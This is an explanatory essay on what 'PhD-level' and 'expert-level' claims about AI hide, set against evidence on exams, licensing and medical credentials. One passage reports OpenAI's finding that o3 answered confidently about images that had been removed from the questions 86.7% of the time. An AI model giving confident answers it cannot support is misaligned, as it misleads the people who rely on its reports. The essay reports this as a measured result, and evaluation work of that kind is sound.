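# What "PhD-level" and "expert-level" hide about AI capability

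## What do people mean when they call an AI "PhD-level" or "expert-level"?

"PhD-level" and "expert-level" compare an AI system with a person who holds a qualification. AI companies use the terms when they launch a model, journalists repeat them, and policymakers use them as shorthand for what the technology can do. A much-quoted example comes from August 2025, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, presented GPT-5, the new model behind the company's chatbot ChatGPT. He told a briefing that using it felt "like talking to an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. At the launch itself he went further and promised "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything, any area you need", as Smith (2025) reported for Fortune. A convenient name for such phrases is "credential analogy", meaning a description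 of an AI system's ability in terms of a human degree, licence, job grade or exam result.

Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student, then called GPT-5 "PhD-level". A person with a doctorate has normally mastered what schools teach, so anyone who hears the phrase may suppose the same of the AI. Elon Musk had gone further a month earlier, as the BBC noted, calling his own chatbot Grok "better than PhD level in everything". Carissa Véliz of the Institute for Ethics in AI suspected that the GPT-5 launch was "mostly marketing", from an industry that had yet to turn its systems into profits. The phrase is surely part marketing, but it also grew out of published test results, which is why it sounds like a measurement.

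### From exam results to degrees

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a table of its scores on exams for people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company took publicly available exam papers, simulated each exam's conditions and scoring, and converted the final mark into a percentile of human test-takers. If some of the questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data, OpenAI also ran the exam without them and reported the lower score. For the abstract, OpenAI chose the result on a simulated bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers, where GPT-4 scored "around the top 10% of test takers". A later reanalysis lowered that ranking to the 68th percentile of July candidates, according to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025).

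The rest of the table is much less even. GPT-4 scored around the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, and the 54th on the writing part. It earned the top mark of 5 in Advanced Placement biology and art history, which are college-level courses for high school pupils, but a 2 in both English courses. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, its rating was below the 5th percentile. Someone could use these scores to call GPT-4 either a strong law graduate or a weak student of literature. OpenAI wrote in the abstract that the model was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

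The PhD comparison appeared in September 2024 with o1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. To compare a system with people, they also need a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to supply one, and o1 outscored them.

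In this use, "PhD-level" meant answering more questions correctly than a recruited group of PhD holders did on one set of questions. OpenAI wrote that o1 had proved better only at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve", which did not make it more capable than a PhD in all respects. The overall score also combined very different results across subjects. On a single attempt, o1 correctly answered 92.8% of the physics questions, 69.2% of the biology questions and 64.7% of the chemistry questions.

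Other human ranks in the same announcement depended on conditions that human contestants don't get. OpenAI placed o1 among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad, based on a score of 13.9 out of 15. To get that score, OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts at each problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 11.1. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further for programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It placed at the 49th percentile with the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allowed, and scored above the gold-medal threshold with 10,000. The scores are all genuine, but whether the model counts as an "average contestant" or a "gold medallist" depends on how many attempts one considers fair.

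By August 2025, the careful qualification was gone from the headline, and Altman was describing an expert in anything. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) uses the words "PhD‑level intelligence" in a passage on conversational tone, not among the test results. The passage explains that the new model flatters less, uses fewer emojis, and should feel like a helpful friend with that level of intelligence.

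### Four claims in one phrase

Over those two and a half years a single family of phrases came to cover at least four claims about a model:

1. The exam claim: it passed a test that professionals take.
2. The score claim: it scored above credential holders on a set of questions.
3. The work claim: it does their work as well as they do.
4. The trust claim: people can rely on it as they rely on a credential holder.

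None of these implies the next. A model can pass an exam with lower marks than most people in the profession. It can outscore the profession on questions and still do the job badly. It can also do the job well on most days and give no warning on the days it doesn't.

The opening line of OpenAI's GPT-5 launch post offered "expert-level intelligence" to everyone, a phrase that covered several claims the post then addressed separately. For the score claim, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 pro, the version with the longest reasoning, got 88.4% on GPQA. For the work claim, it cited an internal benchmark of tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics, sales and engineering. GPT-5 was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases", which was a striking result for 2025, though it also means that the experts did better in roughly the other half. OpenAI was more cautious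 about trust, at least in medicine. It told users that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional" and that they should think of it as a partner for understanding results and preparing questions for their doctors.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. The exam claim depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its users say it measures. A bar exam may sort law graduates well and still measure something different in a system that learned from an enormous amount of text. The score claim depends heavily on who the people in the human baseline were, whether they answered questions in their own field, and how hard they tried. Neither kind of evidence settles the work claim, because real jobs include long, poorly specified tasks that nobody has turned into questions with an answer key.

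The trust claim is stronger still, because it also covers how a system behaves when it doesn't know the answer and who is responsible for the damage when it is wrong. OpenAI measured part of this for GPT-5 by removing all the images from a benchmark of questions about images and counting how often a model answered confidently anyway. Its earlier reasoning model o3 did so 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Counting correct answers on the intact benchmark would not have revealed this tendency in o3, which a client would want to know about in a human consultant.

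The phrases may also do practical harm by affecting trust, because people act on it. Delegating means handing a task to an AI system instead of doing it or giving it to another person. Oversight means checking the AI's work while it is in progress or before anyone uses it, with the power to correct or reject it. People who hear "expert" might reasonably delegate more and oversee less, since that is how they treat human experts. If the system then errs, the result can be overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong and the person could have caught the mistake. OpenAI listed over-reliance among the risks of GPT-4 in the same document that publicised the exam scores.

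The opposite error is just as possible. Someone who sees a "PhD-level" system make a schoolchild's mistake may dismiss the label as hype and not give the system work that it would have done better than anyone in the office.

### The dispute over the phrase

A month after the GPT-5 launch, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate, rejected the "PhD-level" description. At a summit organised by the All-In podcast, he said competitors liked to call their systems "PhD intelligences", and "I think that's nonsense." Tangermann reports his reasoning in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*. Hassabis granted that the systems of the time had "some capabilities that are PhD level", but said they were not generally capable. Chatbots could still fail at high school maths or simple counting if a user phrased the question in a certain way. He said they also couldn't spot a pattern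 in one subject and apply it in another, as great scientists can.

This is an objection to Altman's ladder. If AI systems gained abilities in the order people do, one with doctoral skills would not make counting mistakes, but in 2025 such systems did. The point about great scientists is a weaker criticism of the label, since many people with PhDs never carry an idea from one field into another. Hassabis was measuring the systems against artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people in every area, which is a much higher standard than a PhD. He was also talking about a rival's product, and Tangermann points out that DeepMind's own Gemini 2.5 made similar errors. Hassabis and OpenAI mostly agreed on the facts. In its o1 announcement, OpenAI had said that outscoring PhDs on some problems did not make a model their equal in everything. They disagreed about whether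 a phrase that describes a person's overall ability fairly summarizes success on some tasks.

In *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?*, the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025) proposed a testable meaning for the phrase: "the ability to understand a (well-presented) research paper or talk in the field". Fortnow chose this over stored knowledge, which anyone can look up. Many doctoral programmes already test this ability by giving candidates a list of papers and asking about them in an oral exam. Fortnow tried it on GPT-5 with two recent papers on Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network. One paper proved the algorithm optimal and the other proved that it was not, so a good answer had to explain how both could hold. Fortnow found the replies more technical than ideal and thought a good student might have worked harder for an intuitive picture, but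 judged that the model "would likely have passed the oral exam".

A commenter on the post argued that oral exams work for people because people cannot remember a great deal without understanding it. This points to a problem with the test's construct validity, because an examiner can reliably infer understanding from fluent answers only when the two go together in the candidate. Another commenter wanted a harder standard, an entity that an adviser could direct to write a publishable thesis. A third thought GPT-5 was as insightful as any good PhD student over a half-hour conversation but unable to stay with one problem for months.

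Fortnow had a similar reservation. He argued that language models could not replace doctoral students, because a doctorate requires original research and the models had mostly not produced any. That was a fair reading in September 2025, but it no longer fits mathematics. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, and published four pages of explanation with about 17 million lines of code. Xinhua's *11月全球AI发展盘点* (2026) reports that formal verification, in which a computer checks each step, has confirmed the proof. "PhD-level" would now understate the best mathematical work of these systems. But for someone who wants a tax return checked, such a proof supports the trust claim no better than an exam score does.

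### Nobel prizes and professional work in 2026

The habit has continued since GPT-5, and the credentials have become grander. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey Anthropic published in October 2026, found that 39% of US adults and 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a "Nobel-level discovery" by 2030. The survey polled 10,980 adults from an online panel and 1,334 employees in August. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the questionnaire listed eight tasks, from everyday email to the Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. That is an odd standard for the last task, since hardly any skilled professional makes a discovery of that rank. The public's view was not very settled either. When the pollsters repeated the question in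 September, the public figure was 44%, the largest change on any item.

The public was far more cautious when the same survey asked about ordinary work. Only 5% of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with more than half of Anthropic's staff. Evidently many people find it easy to imagine an AI that makes prize-winning discoveries but still can't do most of their job. They may be wrong about the date, but they are drawing a distinction between an impressive achievement and a whole job that the phrase "PhD-level" obscures.

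OpenAI has recently promoted its models less by comparing them to people with degrees. When GPT-6 Astra came out in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The same article reports that outside researchers objected that the model's record scores owed much to heavy prompt tuning. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November and promoted it with a result on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. It scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 5% of the Claude model's cost, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) put the comparison with Claude in its headline, and Xinhua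 described the model as clearly better at complex professional tasks.

A benchmark of professional tasks gives more direct evidence of whether AI can do professional work than a set of science questions does, so the newer language improves on "PhD-level" in that respect. But a 5.5-point lead only compares one model with another. An employer deciding what to delegate would still need to know how a competent professional does on the same tasks and what the model's failures look like.

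## What does a human credential certify?

Doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs earn their credentials in different ways, and people who rely on those credentials can expect different things from each. Medicine has the most demanding route to practice in the United States. Researchers have also studied it closely, which is why much of the evidence on whether credentials work is about doctors.

### Three routes

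A future physician first earns a medical degree, usually over four years. Most also take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a three-part exam that state medical boards use in deciding whom to license. At least two committees of experts review every question, according to USMLE. Step 1 tests the basic sciences, Step 2 tests the clinical knowledge a doctor needs to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 tests whether the doctor can treat them independently, according to the American Medical Association's *USMLE® Step 1 & 2*. Students normally take the first two steps before they graduate and the third during their hospital training, as the Federation of State Medical Boards explains in *About Physician Licensure*, and a graduate who has passed Step 2 still can't practise alone.

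The hospital training is called residency and lasts three years or more in most specialties. It is supervised practice, meaning real work under a qualified person who checks it and answers for it. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits the programs, distinguishes three levels of supervision in its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), a proposed revision of its rules. At the closest level, the supervisor is in the room for the key parts of the visit or follows it live by video. At the next level, the supervisor isn't watching but is immediately available. At the loosest level, the supervisor reviews the case and gives feedback afterwards. Residents must tell patients what their role is, and the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, remains ultimately responsible for the patient's care.

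The next stage is licensure, which is legal permission to practise a profession that a public authority can grant and withdraw. Every physician practising in the US needs a license from a state or other jurisdiction, according to Garvey's *Medical licensing requirements* (2026). Licensing boards also consider applicants' physical, mental and moral fitness, and set a minimum period of training after medical school. Alabama requires one year from graduates of American schools and three from graduates of foreign ones, according to the FSMB's *State-Specific Requirements For Initial Medical Licensure*. Board certification is a separate credential that covers a specialty such as internal medicine. The law doesn't require it, and the FSMB's *Pathway to Licensure* lists maintaining it under "if desired". Doctors who want to keep it must continue to prove their knowledge, and the American Board of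 Internal Medicine (ABIM) introduced a continuous assessment for this purpose in 2022.

A physician can also lose the license. Grounds for discipline include fraud, neglect of a patient and failure to meet the standard of care, the level of skill and caution the law expects of a competent physician. The FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* lists penalties ranging from a reprimand or compulsory training to revocation. The FSMB's database holds more than two million physician records, and when one state disciplines a doctor, the FSMB has 24 hours to alert the other states where that doctor is licensed. Boards use these powers routinely. At a single meeting in December 2025, the Texas Medical Board (2025) disciplined 13 physicians, and four of the orders concerned the standard of care. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* records 3,938 cases opened that year, among about 65,000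 licensees. Patients can separately sue for malpractice.

An American lawyer's training has most of the same parts as a doctor's, but usually no residency. A candidate earns a three-year law degree, then passes the bar exam and, in most states, a separate ethics test. Examiners also review the candidate's character, including criminal convictions, unpaid debts and the honesty of the application itself. Once admitted, lawyers owe clients competence, confidentiality and loyalty, and must usually take continuing education. The state's highest court can suspend or disbar those who break the rules. In most states, though, new lawyers can take on clients immediately, with nobody checking their work. Law therefore relies more on the bar exam than medicine does on the USMLE. OpenAI chose a bar exam for GPT-4's headline result, and in law an exam score comes unusually close to being enough to qualify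 someone.

To earn a PhD, by contrast, a candidate spends several years on original research, writes it up as a dissertation, and defends it before a committee of specialists. The university then awards the degree without involving a public authority. It can revoke the degree for fraud in the dissertation, but not for bad advice the holder gives later. The degree creates no legal duty to clients, and most PhD holders don't have clients. When they do, the state requires more than the degree. For example, someone with a PhD in clinical psychology generally can't treat patients independently without a license, which requires supervised hours and another exam.

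A PhD shows that its holder once discovered something new in a narrow field and convinced specialists of it. A license shows that its holder met a minimum standard for the ordinary work of a profession, and that an authority still allows them to do that work. Most good family doctors have never written a dissertation, but they can help someone with chest pain when many brilliant PhDs could not. An AI company that calls its model "PhD-level" is therefore using a credential that gives clients less protection than a license does. The degree certifies research, and a computer-checked proof is much better evidence of that than a score on science questions.

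### From knowing to doing

Medical educators have long worried that exams test the wrong thing. In 1990 the American educator George Miller argued that medical schools relied too much on testing what students knew and too little on how they would behave in a real consultation, as Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019) recount in *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education*. Miller arranged clinical competence in a pyramid of four levels, and each one calls for a different kind of test. Chest pain makes a convenient example:

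- **Knows:** the student can list the causes of chest pain. A multiple-choice exam can test this.
- **Knows how:** the student can read a written case and work out the likely cause. Essays and problem-solving exercises can test this.
- **Shows how:** the student can question and examine an actor who plays the patient, while an examiner watches.
- **Does:** the doctor handles real patients with chest pain on an ordinary night shift. Miller's phrase for this level, which *The ASK-SEAT* quotes, was "functioning independently in a clinical practice". Only evidence from actual work can establish it.

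*A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education* (2026) adopted the pyramid's four levels for teaching clinicians about AI. Critics find the pyramid too static to capture performance in a real workplace, where conditions keep changing, according to *Emergency residents' self-perceived readiness for practice*. Cruess and colleagues added a fifth level to the original four, "Is", for the values and professional identity a doctor develops over time. Exam questions, including those behind the "PhD-level" claims of 2024, test the lower two levels. Benchmarks of multi-step professional tasks come closer to testing "shows how".

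Residency moves a trainee from "shows how" to "does" without putting patients at too much risk. Many programs now manage the transition with entrustable professional activities (EPAs), which are pieces of real work, such as admitting a new patient, that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee is ready. The guide *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators* explains that competencies describe the learner, whereas EPAs describe the work. *The development of a framework of entrustable professional activities* reports how Ireland drew up EPAs for its intern year, the first year after medical school. The draft had nine, including "engage in personal and professional development". Ten of the 40 people who answered a consultation objected that this didn't meet the definition of an EPA, and the final framework has seven.

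For each activity, the supervisor decides how much supervision the trainee needs. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* describes a five-level scale. At level 1, the supervisor doesn't trust the trainee to do the task at all. At level 2, the trainee may do it with the supervisor in the room. At level 3, the supervisor can be elsewhere but double-checks every finding, and by level 5 the trainee works unsupervised. Interns in Ireland have to reach level 4 on a different scale, where they work independently while a supervisor is "on-site and available, just in case". With some other scales, supervisors report afterwards what they actually did. Their answers range from "I had to perform the procedure" to "I didn't need to be there", according to *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments*.

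The right level of supervision can change from one patient to the next. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior medical student about to take the history of a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might let the student go in alone and judge the result from the student's report. If the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain, the supervisor might want to be in the room. The student would be equally skilled in both cases, but a missed detail could do far more harm in the second.

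Even with entrustable professional activities (EPAs), deciding when to trust a trainee with a task still involves guesswork. *Ward rounds in internal medicine*, a study of a checklist for observing trainees, reports no known gold standard for these decisions. They also depend on who the supervisor is and how well they and the trainee know each other. But unlike "expert-level", an EPA rating at least specifies the task and how much checking it needs.

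### How a score comes to mean something

A licensing board uses an exam lasting a few hours or days to make a decision about a whole career. Michael Kane, a testing specialist who later directed research for the organisation that writes much of the American bar exam, developed an influential account of what could justify basing such a decision on a test. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* explains the two stages of the approach in his 1990 essay, *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*. The people who use a test first state every inference that leads from a score to a decision. They then check whether the evidence supports each one.

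*Validation of educational assessments* sets out four such inferences, and an essay question on a bar exam can illustrate them:

1. **Scoring:** the mark reflects the quality of the answer. This fails if two graders would give the same essay very different marks.
2. **Generalization:** the candidate would do about as well on another set of questions. This fails if the candidate was lucky with the topics.
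3. **Extrapolation:** people who do well on the exam also do well with real clients. This fails if the exam rewards something that clients don't need.
4. **Implications:** the score is a good enough reason to admit one candidate and turn another away.

A test can do well on the early steps and still fail to justify the decision. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* (2026), for example, evaluates a checklist for judging how well people prepare a surgical robot for an operation. The checklist's yes-or-no items made scoring dependable, and independent raters supplied the main evidence for generalization. The case for extrapolation was only partial, although the test used a working robot. The researchers concluded that trainers could use the checklist to give feedback, but that it did not yet justify accrediting anyone.

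On this view, it makes little sense to call a test valid without saying what for. *Assessing professional competence in optometry* points out that a credentialing exam may be valid for one purpose and not for another. A bar exam could be a reasonable way to keep unprepared graduates out of the profession but a poor way to choose a trial lawyer. *The interpretation-use argument* (2024) acknowledges that some critics consider Kane's scheme too flexible to be practical. The scheme leaves testers to work out which evidence they need and how much.

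In Kane's terms, o1's result on the GPQA science questions supports the first two inferences. Concluding that the model can do a scientist's work also requires extrapolation, which needs its own evidence. Researchers have tested that kind of extrapolation for human doctors.

### Do better scores mean better care?

Norcini and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, examined 60,958 hospitalizations in Pennsylvania for heart attacks or heart failure. The patients were treated by 2,525 doctors who had graduated from medical schools abroad. After adjusting for severity of illness and for differences between doctors and hospitals, they found that patients were less likely to die in hospital if their doctor had scored higher on Step 2 of the US medical licensing exam. A score one standard deviation higher, or about 20 points,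 was associated with a 4% lower risk of death.

A later study by Norcini's group covered nearly 200,000 hospitalizations and again linked higher scores to better outcomes, according to USMLE's *New Study* (2023). Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, using a method that separates the doctor's influence from the hospital's. In their final sample of 150,907 patients and 1,744 physicians, patients had 6% lower odds of death when their doctor's average score was one standard deviation higher. But differences between physicians accounted for only about 5% of the variation in mortality, compared with about 12% for differences between hospitals.

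Two other results from that analysis are reasons not to take credentials at face value. Board certification had no statistically significant link with mortality once the model included exam scores and the other characteristics. Patients of foreign-trained doctors had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, although states such as Alabama require more training from foreign graduates before licensing them. The extra requirements may be part of the reason.

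*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compares doctors' board certification exam scores with the judgement of supervisors who watched them work. Supervisors rate every resident on scales called Milestones, which cover areas such as medical knowledge, patient care, communication and professionalism. The study followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospitalizations of patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the exam had an 8.0% lower rate of death within seven days and a 9.3% lower rate of readmission than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. The average seven-day death rate was 3.5%, so the difference in deaths is roughly three per thousand hospitalizations.

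Supervisors' ratings predicted none of the outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors had an estimated 2.7% higher death rate, though the margin of error included both a modest decrease and a larger increase. This is evidence against the assumption that watching a person work must reveal more than a written test.

These findings call for some caution because none of the studies assigned patients to doctors at random. Medical Xpress' *New analysis links resident physicians' exam scores to patient survival* (2024) also points out that some of the researchers, including Gray, work for the board that sets the exam. Some of the researchers behind the USMLE reanalysis work for an organisation that sponsors that exam. Bruce Landon, the senior author of the study Medical Xpress covered, told the site that the ratings may still help the people who run training programs.

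Other studies suggest that the ratings do predict some things. In *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025) linked supervisors' ratings of 1,349 new doctors to 87,885 patient surveys from their first year of practice. Doctors with higher ratings for communication got the most favourable answer 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points more often, depending on the question. On the questions about explaining, listening, showing respect and taking enough time, this difference equalled about 16 places on a national percentile scale.

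The evidence from surgery is less consistent. Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, studied 327 new vascular surgeons who had repaired aneurysms in 4,213 patients. Their training ratings predicted major complications only among surgeons from programs with low average ratings. In a program that averaged 3.5 out of 5, a rating one point higher was associated with half the odds of a major complication. The researchers suggest that such programs may have been wary of grade inflation and used more of the rating scale. If so, supervisors' ratings predict poorly partly because many supervisors rate too generously.

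Exams and supervisors seem to measure partly different qualities. A review, *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, found that in family medicine, licensing scores predicted later exam results but not supervisors' ratings. But exam results can also be related to conduct. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* found that British doctors who did badly in postgraduate exams were more likely to face professional sanctions later.

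The evidence is mixed, but some large medical studies count against dismissing AI exam scores on the grounds that tests tell you nothing about real work. However, every doctor in Gray's sample had also finished medical school and residency, so the study shows that a high score is a good sign in someone with that training. It can't show how a high scorer who had never treated a patient would have done.

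### Does requiring a license raise quality?

Economists have also studied whether the public gets better service when the law requires a license. In *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* (2017), the economist Morris Kleiner found little evidence that licensing had improved quality in many fields, although it had raised prices. The review *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect US Consumers and Workers?* (2020) reached much the same conclusion about existing research. Between a fifth and a third of American workers needed a license at the time.

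Some of these studies concern skilled medical work. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the dental health of new Air Force recruits from states with stricter and looser rules for dentists, and found that stricter licensing made no difference. Kleiner and three colleagues later found that the rules for nurse practitioners had no effect on mortality or malpractice lawsuits. Both studies appear in the Institute for Justice's *Appendix C*, a table of past research. It also lists a study that found certifying teachers had no effect on pupils' test scores, and one that found a positive result for licensing real estate brokers, measured by consumer complaints. The institute is a law firm that campaigns against licensing, but its summary in *Prior Research Findings* describes the results as mixed, with most studies finding either no relationship between licensing and quality or an inconsistent one.

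These findings are compatible with the ones about exam scores. The medical studies compared licensed doctors with each other, while the economic studies mostly compared stricter rules with looser ones. Exam scores can help us distinguish good doctors from weaker ones even if raising the requirements for everybody achieves little. The economic evidence also covers florists and tour guides, and we can't learn from it what would happen if anyone could perform surgery, because no state allows that. It does suggest that people shouldn't treat a license as proof of good work, for humans or AI.

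### What a credential vouches for

Even where a license does little for average quality, it gives the client things no exam score does. It belongs to one identifiable person, whose record follows them from job to job, while a benchmark score belongs to a particular version of a model tested with particular settings. Professionals are also supposed to know when to refer a case to someone better qualified. That ability may be linked to knowledge, since the top scorers in Gray's study called in specialists 2.4% more often than the bottom scorers.

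| What the credential vouches for | Licensed physician or lawyer | PhD | Does a benchmark score address it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Degree and licensing exam | Coursework, dissertation and defence, in a narrow field | Yes |
| Performance in practice | Residency for physicians; little direct evidence for new lawyers | The dissertation, for research only | Partly, if the tasks resemble real work |
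| Knowing when to refer | Supervision in residency; professional duties of competence | Not covered | Only if the scoring rewards holding back |
| Identity and continuity | A named person with a lasting public record | A named person with a dissertation on file | No |
| Conduct | Character or fitness review, continuing duties and discipline | University rules against research fraud | No, unless the benchmark tests behaviour |
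| Accountability | Authorities can withdraw the license, and clients can sue | No duty to clients from the degree itself | No |

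## Does passing an exam written for people show the same ability in an AI?

An examiner can learn something about a whole career from a licensing exam that takes a day or two, because the people who sit it are alike in ways the exam doesn't test. A law graduate who can answer two hundred questions on contracts and property has almost certainly spent years reading cases. In that time she will also have learned to follow a long document, to notice inconsistencies in someone's story, and to remember on Thursday what a client told her on Monday. The exam mostly doesn't need to test these skills, because few people acquire the knowledge without them.

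An AI system acquires the knowledge an exam tests by training on an enormous amount of text. It may also have picked up the other skills that people with that knowledge usually have, but we can't assume it did.

Suppose that half the candidates for a license have the skill it certifies, and that 90% of the skilled candidates and 10% of the unskilled ones pass the exam. Out of 100 candidates, 45 skilled people and 5 unskilled people pass, so a pass raises the chance that a candidate is skilled from 50% to 90%.

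Now suppose an AI takes the same exam, and we think beforehand that there is a 50% chance it has the skill. It would pass 90% of the time if it had the skill, but it has been trained on so much exam material that it would also pass 90% of the time without the skill. A pass therefore leaves the chance that it has the skill at 50%.

| Invented example | Passes among 50 with the skill | Passes among 50 without it | Chance of skill after a pass |
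|---|---|---|---|
| Human candidates | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| AI systems | 45 | 45 | 50% |

How strongly a pass indicates skill depends on the ratio of a skilled candidate's chance of passing to an unskilled candidate's. For the people in the example, the ratio is nine, so a pass turns even odds of skill into odds of nine to one. For the AI, the ratio is one, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged. If an AI without the skill passed half the time, a pass would raise the chance of skill from 50% to 64%.

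The AI may still have the skill, but passing the exam doesn't show that it does. Nobody knows how often a real system without the skill would pass, so researchers have had to study the question indirectly.

### The case against GPT-4's exam results

The simplest way for an AI to pass an exam without the skill it tests is to have seen the questions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, raised this possibility in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, soon after OpenAI published GPT-4's exam scores in 2023. Their best evidence came from programming contests. Horace He had noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent easy ones. The model's training data ended in September 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor tried problems from different parts of that year and found that GPT-4 regularly solved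 easy ones from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. Easy problems don't become much harder within a week, so GPT-4 had most likely memorized the earlier ones. It could also produce a link to the contest a problem came from when given only the problem's title, although it had no internet access.

OpenAI had checked its exams for this kind of overlap by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. Narayanan and Kapoor called the method brittle because it would miss a question that appeared in the training data with different names and numbers. They conceded that the contest results in OpenAI's report came from recent problems, and that the bar exam behind its headline claim was probably new.

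Their second objection applies even when the exam questions are new. Bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so a system that has studied thousands of them can answer new ones with shallower reasoning than a person would need. As they put it, "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." Professional exams also emphasize subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and give little weight to practical skills that are hard to test on paper.

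The first objection has weakened more than the second. Claude couldn't have memorized the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic made with it and announced in November 2026, because no earlier proof existed. But such a proof isn't evidence about whether bar exam questions are a good sample of legal work, and in 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor relied more on arguments than measurements on that point.

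### Measurement invariance

Narayanan and Kapoor also cited the linguist Emily Bender, who had argued that tests designed for people lack construct validity when applied to bots. Testing theory has a more exact way to put this. A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing, in the same way, in two different groups of test-takers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition:

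F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the score, ξ is the ability behind it, g is a group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that among test-takers with the same ability y, knowing someone's group doesn't help you predict their score. Psychologists often use it to check whether a test is biased against a group such as non-native speakers. In the invented example, people and AIs who lacked the skill had the same ability, but the people passed 10% of the time and the AIs passed 90% of the time, so the exam was not invariant.

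Nobody can observe an ability directly, so researchers examine the pattern of answers instead. The main method, confirmatory factor analysis, describes the score on each question i as

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

In this formula, α_i is the question's starting level, λ_i is how steeply the score rises with ability, and ε_i is noise. Researchers estimate these values once from people's answers and once from AI systems' answers. If the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, they reject invariance in its strong form. A weaker form requires only the slopes, known as factor loadings, to match. For example, a question with a steep slope for law graduates separates strong graduates from weak ones, but if its slope for AI systems were flat, their scores on it would not show which system was better at law.

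Sühr and colleagues argue that without such a check, nobody should treat an AI's score on a human test as evidence of the human trait. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number although the robot has no pulse. Their most detailed case concerns personality questionnaires. If a model rates both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" at 4 out of 5, the scoring reverses the second answer to a 2, and the average is 3, close to an ordinary person's score. Some chatbots tend to give the same answer to opposite statements, so they can get a "human-like" score while contradicting themselves.

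This argument is stronger for personality tests than for exams. A statement like "I am talkative" has no correct answer, and a personality score means something only because people's answers correlate in a certain way. But an exam question about the deadline for an appeal has a correct answer, and a system that gives it has got something right, however it got there. The problem arises when someone takes the exam score as a sign of anything more than correct answers.

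An exam may not show the same ability in an AI as in a person, because questions that are hard for people are not always hard for language models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that on American school tests, models' answers tracked how hard students found the questions mainly in reading and eighth-grade history. Some models were more confident of the right answer when a question was harder for people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) also reports that ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam. An examiner can assume that a person who solves the hard questions could have solved the easy ones, but that assumption is less safe with these models.

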